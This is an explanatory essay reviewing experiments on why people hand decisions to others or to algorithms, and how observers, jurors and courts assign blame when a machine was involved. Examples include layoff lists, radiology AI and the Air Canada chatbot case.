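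Participants chose a lottery more often when it was preselected. Grüner and Rohde estimated from these choices what the additional decision was worth to people. Its average value was negative, though about 41% of participants valued it positively, and the estimates ranged from −11% to 8% of the lottery's payoffs. These figures depend on a statistical model in which people differ only in their attitudes to risk and to choosing. If some participants took the preselected lottery because it stood out or because they saw the preselection as a hint, the estimates would wrongly include this as a dislike of choosing.

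Grüner and Rohde compare the preselected lottery to a product labeled "Amazon's Choice", which customers can accept or ignore. They had wondered whether people who enjoy choosing would reject good recommendations just to choose for themselves. Some may do so, but on average their participants leaned toward accepting them. Earlier surveys had found that people like choosing from larger sets, but most of those choices were hypothetical, and people may enjoy an additional choice more when nothing depends on it.

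These results are easier to reconcile with a taste for control if people enjoy being the one who decides but dislike the work of deciding. Freundt and colleagues' participants had already compared ten similar pairs of lotteries before they put a price on choosing, and neither option could be a mistake. They could therefore enjoy choosing with little of the work. Participants who were new to Dykstra and colleagues' problems had to compare up to five investments each time, and they let Pat choose more than half of the time.

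### What we can infer when someone lets go

People may therefore give up control without wanting to avoid responsibility. Participants in these experiments gave it up when the choice affected only themselves and nobody would have blamed them. A wish to avoid effort may even explain some of the payments that looked like responsibility aversion in Gürdal and colleagues' experiment, since a person who stops deciding for her partner has one less decision to think about. But it doesn't easily explain why considerate participants were more likely to pay when a loss was likely.

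The same doubt applies to the manager who lets a program choose whom to lay off. If she turns to it before opening any of the thirty personnel files, she may just want to avoid reading them. If she has read them all and written down four names, but then uses the program's list instead, she saves little work, so she probably has another motive.

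## Why do people pass on decisions that affect others?

A manager who has chosen four people to lay off, but then uses a program's list instead, may want to avoid blame or regret. Or she may have stopped trusting her own list because other people's jobs depend on it. Experiments support both explanations. If she fears blame, making her answer for the program's choices should persuade her to decide for herself, but if she doubts her judgment, she needs evidence that it is sound.

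### Finding someone who can take the blame

In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published seven experiments in which people chose meals, hotels, investments or tasks. The three researchers wrote in an Irish Times article, *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*, that participants were two to three times as likely to delegate a choice if it affected someone else and the options were unappealing.

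Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one experiment in which participants imagined that either they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip, and that they could leave the booking to an office manager. They were more likely to do so when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels. Steffel attributes this to people caring more about avoiding blame for a bad outcome than about getting credit for a good one.

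To find out how much of this was fear of the boss, the researchers gave all participants a list of unappealing hotels and asked some to book for themselves, some for a boss who would know who had chosen, and some for a boss who would not know. People delegated more when the boss would know, but even those whose boss would never find out delegated more than those booking for themselves. Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* concludes that the prospect of feeling responsible for another person's bad outcome is enough to make many people delegate. Participants may also have thought that an office manager would know the boss's tastes better than they did, although that would be a reason to delegate the choice between five-star hotels too.

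This explains their choice of delegate less well. In another experiment, participants could pass a decision to a coworker with or without relevant expertise. They generally preferred the expert, but when the options were unappealing, they delegated to anyone who could take responsibility for the outcome. They delegated less if they would remain officially responsible. They also avoided delegating to subordinates, even when the subordinate would be officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway. They were no more inclined to put off a choice or flip a coin when it affected someone else, although either would have spared them from choosing, at least for a while.

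A computer program's place in this ranking is unclear. If the manager sees it as like a junior employee, she should expect to be blamed for its list and gain little by using it. If she sees it as the company's official system, which her superiors bought and approved, she may feel that they have taken over the responsibility. The evidence is also weaker because the hotel bookings were imaginary.

### Regret without anyone else to blame you

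People also delegate choices that affect only themselves, when nobody else has a reason to blame them. *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) argues that they do so to avoid regret they expect to feel.

A pilot study first tested whether people expect delegating a choice to relieve them of responsibility. In it, 196 people ranked 14 flavours of ice cream and then imagined that only their fourth and fifth favourites were available. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected to feel 5.91 responsible if they chose a flavour themselves and disliked it, but 4.52 if they asked Jenny, the server, to choose. The responsibility they assigned to Jenny rose from 1.69 when they chose to 3.27 when she did.

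They still felt most of the responsibility, however, since asking someone else to choose is itself a decision. Counting from 1, the lowest possible answer, they kept about 72% of the responsibility they would have felt for their own choice (3.52 out of 4.91 points), and they thought they were more responsible than Jenny.

Steffel and Williams then ran eight experiments, most of which varied how hard a choice was. In one, 366 students were going to receive free earphones. When the options were two similar pairs of earbuds, 28% asked the experimenter to choose for them. When the options were earbuds and a pair that went over the head, only 11% did. In an imaginary medical case, 20% of participants would leave a decision about neck surgery to their doctor when the facts were in plain language, and 38% when the same facts were in medical jargon.

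As the experiments with investment problems showed, people may delegate difficult choices to avoid the effort of making them. Steffel and Williams tried to rule this out by varying the importance of a choice between two physicians. Some of the 815 participants imagined that their choice would bind them for a year, and others that they could switch at any time. More people delegated when the choice was difficult (44%) than when it was easy (29%), but its importance made no significant difference. If people delegated because the choice wasn't worth the effort, we would expect them to delegate less when it bound them for a year. But the test was rather weak, since the year-long commitment raised the decision's average importance rating only from 4.56 to 4.93 out of 7.

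Another experiment asked 403 people to imagine choosing a foreign film to rent, with a friend who offered to pick. When the friend had seen both films, 57% of people delegated the easier choice and 79% the harder one. When the friend had seen neither, 30% delegated the easier choice and 54% the harder one. People may therefore want help with a hard choice even from somebody who knows no more than they do, though the friend's knowledge of the films made at least as much difference as the difficulty of the choice.

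Only the fourth experiment directly compared regret with disappointment. We can be disappointed by any outcome worse than we had hoped, whoever chose it, but we regret an outcome only if we feel responsible for it. The 823 participants said how much they would like Jenny to choose their ice cream, then imagined being unhappy with a flavour they had chosen themselves. Some questions measured regret, such as how much they would want to kick themselves, and others measured disappointment, such as how far events beyond their control would be the cause. Regret predicted delegation directly, while disappointment predicted it only indirectly, because people who expected to be more disappointed also expected more regret.

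This fits the theory, but regret explained little of the effect. In Steffel and Williams' statistical model, harder choices increased the wish to delegate by between 0.18 and 0.41 points on a seven-point scale through the feeling of difficulty alone, and by another 0.003 to 0.04 points through the regret that difficulty produced. The feeling of difficulty might include regret that the questions missed, but it might also include effort or uncertainty. Participants also answered the questions about regret after saying whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have been justifying what they had already said.

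The same experiment also helps explain the hotel results. When people were choosing ice cream for themselves, they were no more willing to delegate when they had ranked both flavours low. Bad options seem to make people delegate mainly when the choice is for someone else.

*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) provides better evidence that people delegate to have someone to blame, since in its experiment real money was at stake and skill was irrelevant. About 800 online investors made a series of choices between lotteries, and could pay to copy some of an earlier participant's choices. In the simplest task, two lotteries paid the same two amounts on a coin toss, but one paid the larger amount for heads and the other for tails. Nobody can be better than anyone else at that choice, yet a surprisingly large fraction of investors paid either 10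 pence or £1 to delegate it.

Effort can't easily explain this, because delegating meant picking one of five earlier participants, which is more work than picking heads or tails. The investors weren't all chasing past winners either, because one version of the experiment hid the earlier participants' winnings. Investors in that version still saw ratings of the earlier participants' skill, which may have led some to believe that skill mattered. But if most of these investors understood the task, they were paying to avoid making the wrong choice themselves. Some people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who paid to have someone else choose between equally good lotteries may have had the same motive.

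### Needing to be surer for others

A different line of research, at the University of Zurich, began with the idea that people are less willing to decide for others because they want to be surer of the answer. In *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions* (Edelson, Polania and colleagues, 2018), participants could make a decision themselves or leave it to their group. In some trials only the decision-maker gained or lost by the outcome, and in others the whole group did. Almost all participants needed more certainty when deciding for the group, according to ZNZ News' *Lead or follow*.

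Suppose a participant will decide for herself if she is at least 75% sure of the best option, but will decide for her group only if she is at least 85% sure. If she is 95% sure, she decides in both cases, and if she is 60% sure, she delegates in both. She decides for herself but delegates for the group only when she is between 75% and 85% sure.

Edelson and colleagues also found that attitudes to risk, losses and ambiguity (not knowing the odds) did not account for responsibility aversion. How much people liked to be in control did not explain it either, according to the University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow*. In a summary for an Oxford seminar, Edelson and colleagues add that social orientation did not explain who chose to lead. In Gürdal and colleagues' experiment, however, caring about others made a difference when a loss was likely. The results may differ because Gürdal and colleagues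 measured what people would pay to avoid a particular gamble, whereas Edelson and colleagues were trying to explain how much more often people delegated when deciding for a group than for themselves.

Participants whose need for certainty rose less when they decided for the group had higher leadership scores. But they did not win more money for their groups than people who preferred to decide with others. An organisation that promotes people because they are happy to decide for everyone may therefore get more decisions from them without getting better decisions.

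In this experiment, participants who left a decision to the group also shared responsibility for it. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records that her colleagues agreed with a diagnosis, which helps her defend herself against both regret and a malpractice charge. A participant who turned to the group when she was unsure may have wanted a better answer, or to share responsibility if the answer was wrong.

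The researchers also did not ask participants how sure they were. This matters because people might delegate a group's decision either because they require more confidence or because they have less. For example, suppose a person requires 75% confidence to decide for herself and is 80% sure. When deciding for the group, she might still be 80% sure but require 85%, or she might still require 75% but be only 74% sure.

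### Losing confidence but not accuracy

Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, therefore measured confidence directly, in a task without gambles. Participants saw two circles for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with between 52 and 74, and said which had more. Because every trial had a right answer, the researchers could compare how well people did with how well they thought they had done.

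Groups of four strangers introduced themselves and played two games as a team, then worked in separate cubicles. On some trials, a correct answer earned money only for the participant who gave it, and on others it earned the same amount for every member of the group. After each answer, participants rated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%.

Participants had the best chance of winning the prize if they honestly rated how likely their answer was to be correct, for much the same reason that honest bids are best in the procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The computer drew a number from 1 to 100. If it was below the participant's rating, she won the prize if her answer was correct. If it was above her rating, she entered a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. Suppose she has an 80% chance of being right. If she rates herself at 80%, she has an 82% chance of winning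 the prize. Her chance falls to 80% if she says 60%, because she will sometimes swap her answer for a worse lottery, or if she says 100%, because she will miss some better ones.

Participants were as accurate when they answered for the group as when they answered for themselves, but less confident. The average drop in confidence was about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which can't be much more than one percentage point on a scale from 50% to 100%. The drop was about the same size when participants could look at the dots for as long as they liked, so time pressure alone doesn't explain it.

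Participants might have wrongly believed that they did worse under pressure. To test this, Bao and colleagues told another 108 people after each trial whether they had been right, and after every ten trials how often they had been right. Only two people's accuracy differed significantly between answering for themselves and answering for the group. The feedback made people more confident overall, and their confidence now matched their accuracy when they answered only for themselves. But they were still less confident when they answered for the group, and this gap did not shrink as they received more feedback.

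A correct answer for the group was also worth four times as much in total, and the larger sum alone might have made people nervous. In another experiment, 50 people worked only for themselves, for either 15 or 60 points. They took slightly longer when the prize was larger but weren't less confident. The estimate was just precise enough to rule out a drop in confidence as large as the one in the group experiments. The first of the Munich experiments on risk didn't include a check like this.

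People who felt closer to their group lost more confidence when they were responsible for it, although the evidence was weaker among those who received feedback. In Gürdal and colleagues' experiment, some of the considerate people who paid to avoid deciding may also have trusted themselves less with the money of someone they cared about. However, participants in the confidence study who gave more money to their group than to outsiders in a separate task did not lose more confidence.

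### Comparing oneself with an expert

Bao and colleagues argue that people decide whether to delegate by comparing their confidence in themselves with their confidence in the delegate. They may also prefer one or the other for its own sake. In the notation used here, a person delegates if

D − S + P > 0,

where D is how likely she thinks the delegate is to be right, S is how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and P is her preference for delegating. P is positive if she likes to be relieved of the decision and negative if she likes to be in charge. With P at zero, she simply goes with whoever she thinks is more likely to be right, which will earn her the most money if her beliefs are accurate.

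Suppose a woman has no preference between deciding and delegating, and can pass a decision to an expert who is right 90% of the time. When only her own money is at stake, she is 91% confident in her answer, so D − S is −1 percentage point and she decides for herself. When her group's money is at stake, her confidence falls to 89%, so D − S is +1 and she delegates. Neither her skill nor the expert's has changed. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, she would decide in both cases, because even at 89% she would be far more confident in herself than in him.

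To test the model, the researchers let participants leave each answer to a panel of experts and told them whether that trial's panel was right 90% or 70% of the time. Participants delegated more often on harder trials and to better experts, as the model predicts. They also delegated more often when deciding for the group than for themselves if the experts were right 90% of the time. There was no significant difference when the experts were right 70% of the time.

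The increase with the better experts was modest. Somebody who delegated half of her own decisions would delegate about 53% of those for the group, whereas delegation doubled or tripled in the experiments with hotels and meals. A person judging dots for three near-strangers has less to feel bad about than one who books a poor hotel for her boss. The difference between the two panels is also less certain than it looks, because the estimate for the weaker experts was too imprecise to rule out an equally large increase.

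In simulations of the model, the fall in confidence alone was enough to produce the increase in delegation, without any change in people's preference for delegating. On average, participants preferred to stay in control whether or not others were affected, and they earned less as a result. Their loss of confidence when they decided for the group may therefore have helped the group, because it led people who delegated too little to delegate more.

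The model can be applied to very accurate machines, but only by inference, because the participants thought they were delegating to experts. Suppose the woman in the example likes being in charge enough to set P at −8 percentage points. She would then keep both decisions if the delegate were right 90% of the time. She is 91% confident about her own decision and 89% confident about her group's, so she would delegate her own only to something that is right more than 99% of the time, and the group's to anything that is right more than 97% of the time. She would let a program that is right 98% of the time make the group's decision but not her own. If people like her are common, then as programs improve, people will hand over decisions about others before their own. Once a program is almost perfect, they should hand over both.

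This assumes people know how accurate the program is, as the participants knew how accurate the experts were. A manager choosing people to lay off can't look up the right answer afterwards, so she can't easily check the program's accuracy or her own.

### Telling fear of blame from self-doubt

Suppose a company announces that whoever signs a layoff list must answer for it, even if a program chose the names. This gives managers who used the program to avoid blame less reason to use it. But a manager who uses it because she doubts her own judgment has as much reason as before, and perhaps more, since she must now answer for the list and thinks the program could make a better one.

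People delegate less when they remain officially responsible, and they are willing to pass unappealing choices to coworkers who know nothing about those choices. Both findings support the first explanation. If self-doubt were the only motive, people should have looked for the most competent delegate, regardless of that person's rank or who was officially responsible.

The evidence from Zurich on self-doubt is better, because the researchers measured confidence and paid people for honest answers. But it doesn't rule out fear of blame, because participants knew that the experimenter would announce to the group what it had earned and whose choices had determined everyone's pay. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that expecting blame or guilt may lower people's confidence. If so, the two explanations overlap, because fear of blame leads people to pass on decisions partly by making them less confident.

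The researchers tried to make delegation blameless by leaving out the trials that participants had passed to experts when they announced how accurate participants had been. The announced figure combined answers given for oneself with answers given for the group, so the wish for a good score gave people equal reason to delegate both kinds and can't easily explain why they delegated more for the group. A more direct test would be to publish the results of delegated decisions for half of the participants and see whether those participants delegated less.

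We know less about whether better calibrated confidence would stop people from delegating. Feedback did not close the gap in confidence, and the participants who received it could not delegate. If people still doubt themselves after hundreds of trials showing that they decide as well for others as for themselves, telling a manager that her past decisions were good may not reassure her much.

This research has produced conflicting recommendations. Steffel proposes reminding leaders that they will be blamed for whatever their subordinates choose. Her article with Williams and Perrmann-Graham suggests that leaders who ought to decide for themselves be reassured that they will not be blamed. Both could work, because people are tempted to delegate when they expect more blame for deciding than for delegating. If a manager expects eight units of blame for a bad list of her own and three for a bad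 list from a program, a company can remove the temptation by raising the three to eight or lowering the eight to three. However, if the company lowers the eight, nobody is held very accountable for a bad list.

A manager who doubts herself needs something other than a reminder of her responsibility, which might even make things worse. *Deciding for others makes us less confident*, from the Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics, suggests shared accountability, written reasons for decisions, and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a decision has failed and work out why. It also suggests that AI tools should show their reasons and how uncertain they are, so that people don't delegate to them automatically.

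### Why the average person still wants to decide

In two experiments, responsibility for others reduced people's wish to decide but did not eliminate it. Gürdal and colleagues found that the average person would give up money to keep deciding for a partner, but that people valued this less than deciding for themselves. Bao and colleagues' participants preferred to stay in control whether or not others were affected, though they delegated a little more when others were.

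Even when delegation doubles or triples, most people may still make the choice themselves. For example, if 10% of people delegate a choice for themselves and 25% delegate the same choice for their boss, delegation is two and a half times as common for the boss, but 75% of people still make the boss's choice.

The way a study measures preferences also matters. Gürdal and colleagues measured how much people would give up to decide or to avoid deciding, so one person's strong wish to decide could outweigh several people's mild wish not to. Researchers who count how often people delegate give each person the same weight. Someone who would happily let the office manager book a hotel, but wouldn't pay to avoid booking it themselves, counts as a delegator when researchers count choices and as indifferent when they measure willingness to pay.

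Gürdal and colleagues' decision-makers already had the right to decide for their partner, and this default may also have made authority look more attractive. In Steffel and Williams' experiments, participants could accept or decline an offer of help. Steffel and Williams suggest that this is why their results differ from those of earlier studies, in which researchers usually determined who would choose, and people wanted to make even tragic medical choices themselves. People may be glad to give a choice away even if they would resent having it taken from them.

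The choices also differed in difficulty. A gamble on a partner's behalf may involve a painful loss, but the decision-maker can see the options and usually knows which one she prefers. By contrast, the hotels were all unappealing, and the dots were sometimes almost impossible to tell apart. In an earlier large experiment on people's own choices, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people were more willing to give up control when they were less sure what they would choose.

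Finally, the experiments differ in whose money was at stake and who took over the decision. In Zurich, the decision-maker's own pay depended on each group decision, so she had a selfish reason to delegate to anyone more accurate than herself. In Gürdal and colleagues' experiment, only the partner's money was at stake, and a person who stopped deciding gave the choice back to him. He might well choose worse than she would have, and she could not tell herself that an expert was deciding for him. The manager's position is closer to the hotel experiments. The jobs at stake are not hers, none of the options are good, and she can pass the choice to something other than the people it will hurt.

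## Who is blamed when a decision was passed to a machine?

When one person delegates a harmful choice to another, observers mostly punish the delegate. Delegating to a machine is a less reliable way to avoid blame. In one experiment, people were slightly more lenient towards someone who had relied on an algorithm, but in others they judged the human more harshly. A Canadian tribunal also made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's bad advice.

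### How much blame a person can pass on

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Suppose Anna must divide 20 points between herself, Ben and two receivers. She can give everyone 5 points, or give herself and Ben 9 each and the receivers 1 each. She can also delegate the choice to Ben, who can't refuse. Ben has the same two options and gains as much from the unfair split as she does.

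Afterwards, one of the receivers can give up a point to take as many as seven from the others, and can divide the loss between them in any way. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40. Receivers said in advance what they would do in every possible case. On average, they would have taken these amounts:

| What happened | Anna's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
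| Anna delegated and Ben chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Anna delegated and Ben chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Anna delegated to a die, which picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Anna avoided about 70% of the punishment by letting Ben make the unfair choice. She was still punished more for his unfair choice than he was for hers. This makes sense because Anna could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it herself, whereas Ben could do nothing once she had kept the decision.

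Participants took advantage of this. Only 17% of people in Anna's position delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when the receivers could. Self-doubt can't easily explain the increase, since it takes no skill to choose between two known splits. Delegating also earned people in Anna's position more, an average of 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When another group played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the receivers did not learn to punish it more.

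Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 30% chance of an unfair split. Anna delegates the choice to Ben, which raises the chance to 40%, and Ben chooses the unfair split, which makes it certain. Anna caused 10 of the 70 percentage points of increase and Ben caused 60, so she bears one-seventh of the responsibility and he bears six-sevenths. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind each person's intentions seemed.

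### Passing the choice to a machine

The die in the last row of the table was computerised and picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Bartling and Fischbacher assumed that chance can't be responsible for anything, so Anna should have taken all the blame if using the die made the unfair split more likely. But she lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when people in this version of the experiment chose the unfair split themselves. Using the die therefore reduced her punishment by about 36%, roughly half the reduction she got with Ben.

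Unlike a die, a layoff program responds to information about the employees, and the company may have chosen it because it seemed better than a human at the job. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, therefore tested a delegate that could be competent or make mistakes. They gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Participants had to work out which pattern came next in a sequence, ignoring colours and irrelevant shapes.

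Participants then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. For about half, the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm. Feier and colleagues had programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room, and participants saw a chart of their potential delegate's error rates. The computer then picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other person earned extra money only if that answer was correct.

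That other person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. Like the receivers in Zurich, they had to say in advance what they would do in each case. Most judgments were generous, and decision-makers received a bonus on average even after a wrong answer, so "punishment" in this experiment means a smaller reward.

When the answer was wrong, people in the group with human delegates received an average of 73 cents if they had relied on their own work and 83 cents if they had delegated, but this difference was not significant. In the group with the algorithm, people received an average of 85 cents for their own mistake and €1.30 for the algorithm's, a significant difference. When the answer was right, delegating did not significantly change the amount people received in either group.

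Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. Their evidence that machines do this better than human delegates is weak, though, because they compared delegating with doing one's own work separately for algorithms and for people, but did not directly test whether the two effects differed. Delegating to the algorithm raised the reward after a mistake by 44 cents, while delegating to a person raised it by 10 cents. Based on their published figures, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if people judged both kinds of delegation alike.

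It is also unclear whether the extra money was forgiveness. Even when the answer was right, people who delegated to the algorithm received 32 cents more than those who did their own work. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large as the difference after a mistake. Some judges may just have approved of using the algorithm.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite. In *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), which also used tasks that affected a third party, observers rewarded people less if they had delegated to a machine. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this, and the researchers concluded that people dislike the use of machines in moral matters in itself.

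The experiments differed in at least two ways that might explain the conflict. Gogoll and Uhl asked impartial observers to judge, while Feier and colleagues asked the people whose pay was at stake. Gogoll and Uhl also used a purely mathematical task, which Feier and colleagues replaced with visual puzzles because people find it hard to believe that a computer will get a sum wrong. But nobody has shown that either difference matters, and the later experiment had only 149 participants, so the conflict could also be due to chance.

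### When the nearest human takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A pilot might be a moral crumple zone if the autopilot fails without warning, the public blames the pilot, and nobody asks about the autopilot's design.

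Elish's claim is about people who work alongside a machine rather than simply handing it a decision. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, 1,801 people recruited online read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team was either two employees or one employee and an AI system. Participants were not told which member had caused the mistake, and they rated how responsible one of the human members was on a slider from 0 to 100.

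In the first study, participants imagined that they were on the team and that an internal audit had blamed it for discriminatory lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human colleague. In the other three studies, replacing the colleague with an AI raised the human's share by 9 to about 14 points. The increase was similar whether participants imagined themselves on the team or judged an employee called Jo.

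Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people accepted more blame when they could have blamed the AI. But the bank was imaginary, so accepting blame had no consequences for them. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, tested for the same effect in a modified dictator game, in which two decision-makers decided together how to divide money. Participants felt no more responsible or guilty when the other decision-maker was a machine than when it was a person.

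The slider may also exaggerate the effect. In most of the studies, one end stood for the employee and the other for the teammate, so participants could not blame the bank's managers or the company that built the AI. Any participant who thought software can't be responsible for anything had to put all the blame on the employee. But participants gave the AI 35% to 52% of the responsibility on average, so many of them must have been willing to blame it.

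The results conflict less than they seem to. Feier and colleagues compared a machine's mistake with the decision-maker's own, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. They could both be right, because a manager might be blamed less for a bad list if a program drew it up than if she did, but more than if a colleague did. Anna's losses follow the same order. She lost over four points when she made the unfair choice herself, about three when a die made it and just over one when Ben did.

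This doesn't explain why people in the experiment by Feier and colleagues got no significant relief from delegating to another person. But the judges in that experiment could change only the decision-maker's pay, so they couldn't punish the delegate instead. The delegate had also made only an honest mistake with a puzzle, whereas Ben chose to enrich himself at the receivers' expense, which gave them a good reason to punish him.

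### Disagreeing with a machine that was right

A team led by Grayson Baird of Brown University tested how jurors might judge a human who wrongly rejects a machine's recommendation. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. In it, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

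According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of mock jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a bleed that an AI had flagged, but 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake whether or not the AI had flagged the abnormality. But when the AI had flagged it, the radiologist had been warned, and jurors may also have concluded that a careful reader would have seen it.

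Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors held the radiologist liable, but only 48.8% did if they heard that half of the AI's alarms were false. It is easier to forgive someone for ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half of jurors to a third if they learned how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed missed by a fairly reliable AI must be hard to see.

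The way the radiologist worked mattered too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which 282 people read about a 50-year-old patient with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner. Penn State reports that the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than against one who had also read it beforehand. The extra reading didn't change the diagnosis, but it showed that the radiologist took some care.

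A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to agree with every alarm the AI raises, even if this means more unnecessary tests and treatment. The manager may be similarly tempted to leave the program's list unchanged, because if she removes a name and that employee later causes a scandal, the original list will be evidence against her. These are inferences, since the jurors judged only radiologists who had missed something, and none who had deferred to a false alarm.

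People also seem to use different standards when a human is supervising a machine. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments in which 1,811 people judged drivers in road accidents where some harm was unavoidable. People judged the driver of an ordinary car by whether they had minimised harm. When the driver was monitoring a self-driving car, people gave more weight to whether the driver's action was right in itself. Someone who takes over from a machine to save more people may therefore get less credit than an ordinary driver who saves the same number.

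### Control and luck

People are easier to blame if they could have acted differently. In one of their studies, Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants how freely each member of the bank team could act. Participants thought the employee had more autonomy than the AI, and this statistically accounted for about 44% of the extra responsibility they gave the employee. Another study tested whether participants blamed the AI less because it seemed to lack a mind. They thought it was less able than a colleague to tell right from wrong or understand feelings, but this did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

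In one version of their game, Bartling and Fischbacher let Anna choose the fair split or delegate, but not choose the unfair split herself. Delegating was therefore her least kind option and the only way she could seek an unfair split. When Ben chose the unfair split, the receivers took significantly less from him than in the original game (2.85 points instead of 3.96). They took slightly more from Anna, but the increase was not significant. Ben's options had not changed, so people seem to judge a delegate partly by what the delegator could have done.

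Observers can also overestimate how much freedom someone had. If the program gives the manager its list an hour before the letters go out, she has the authority to reject it but no time to check it. Her colleagues, who see only her signature, may assume that she considered each name. Elish's moral crumple zone depends on this kind of gap between a person's apparent and actual control.

Bad luck also matters. When Anna delegated, she lost only about a quarter of a point if Ben was fair but 1.31 points if he was unfair, although she had done the same thing. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, the computer's random choice of answer affected the decision-maker's reward more than the decision to delegate did. A correct answer raised the reward by between €1.27 and €1.53, about three times the 44 cents that people gained by blaming a mistake on the algorithm. A manager who worries about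 blame might therefore do better to look for the most accurate program than for something to blame.

By contrast, Nyilasy and colleagues found that the seriousness of the mistake didn't affect how participants divided responsibility. They gave the employee about the same share whether the team had falsified customers' finances or just put the wrong numbers on their files. But the slider measured only how participants divided responsibility, not how angry they were. A worse outcome could therefore increase everybody's blame without changing anyone's share, in which case the manager would still be blamed more for a cruel layoff than for a clerical error.

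### Who does the judging

People judge themselves more gently than others judge them. When participants in the bank studies imagined working with an AI, they assigned themselves an average of 55.6 points of responsibility, but assigned Jo 64.1 in the same position. The gap was about as large when the teammate was a colleague. The manager may therefore be surprised by how much her colleagues blame her, even if she feels more responsible after using a program than she would have after working with a colleague.

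Blame may also go to the superiors of the person who used the machine. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments comparing reactions to similar acts by humans and machines, concludes that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility further up the chain of command. If a manager uses a program to decide whom to lay off, for example, those employees might blame the executive who bought it more than the manager. In the experiments, people also tended to react less negatively when workers lost their jobs to technology than when they lost them to offshoring or temporary foreign workers, but that is a different situation from a machine deciding whom to lay off.

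When people can't reach anyone who seems responsible, they may punish someone who isn't. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where a robot causes harm and there is no suitable person to punish. Feier and colleagues give an example from Arizona, where a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Some residents later attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident.

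### What the courts have decided

Courts decide who is responsible, not whom the public blames. Companies have tried to use their software as an excuse. According to a 2021 draft of Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's *Hiding Behind Machines*, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in its fares in 2017, after its main domestic competitor went bankrupt. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

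Air Canada tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia. The chatbot on its website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages.

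The case was simple because the same company used the chatbot and dealt with the customer. In hiring, an employer may rely on another company's software, and each can blame the other. Derek Mobley, the applicant in the Workday case, had applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent.

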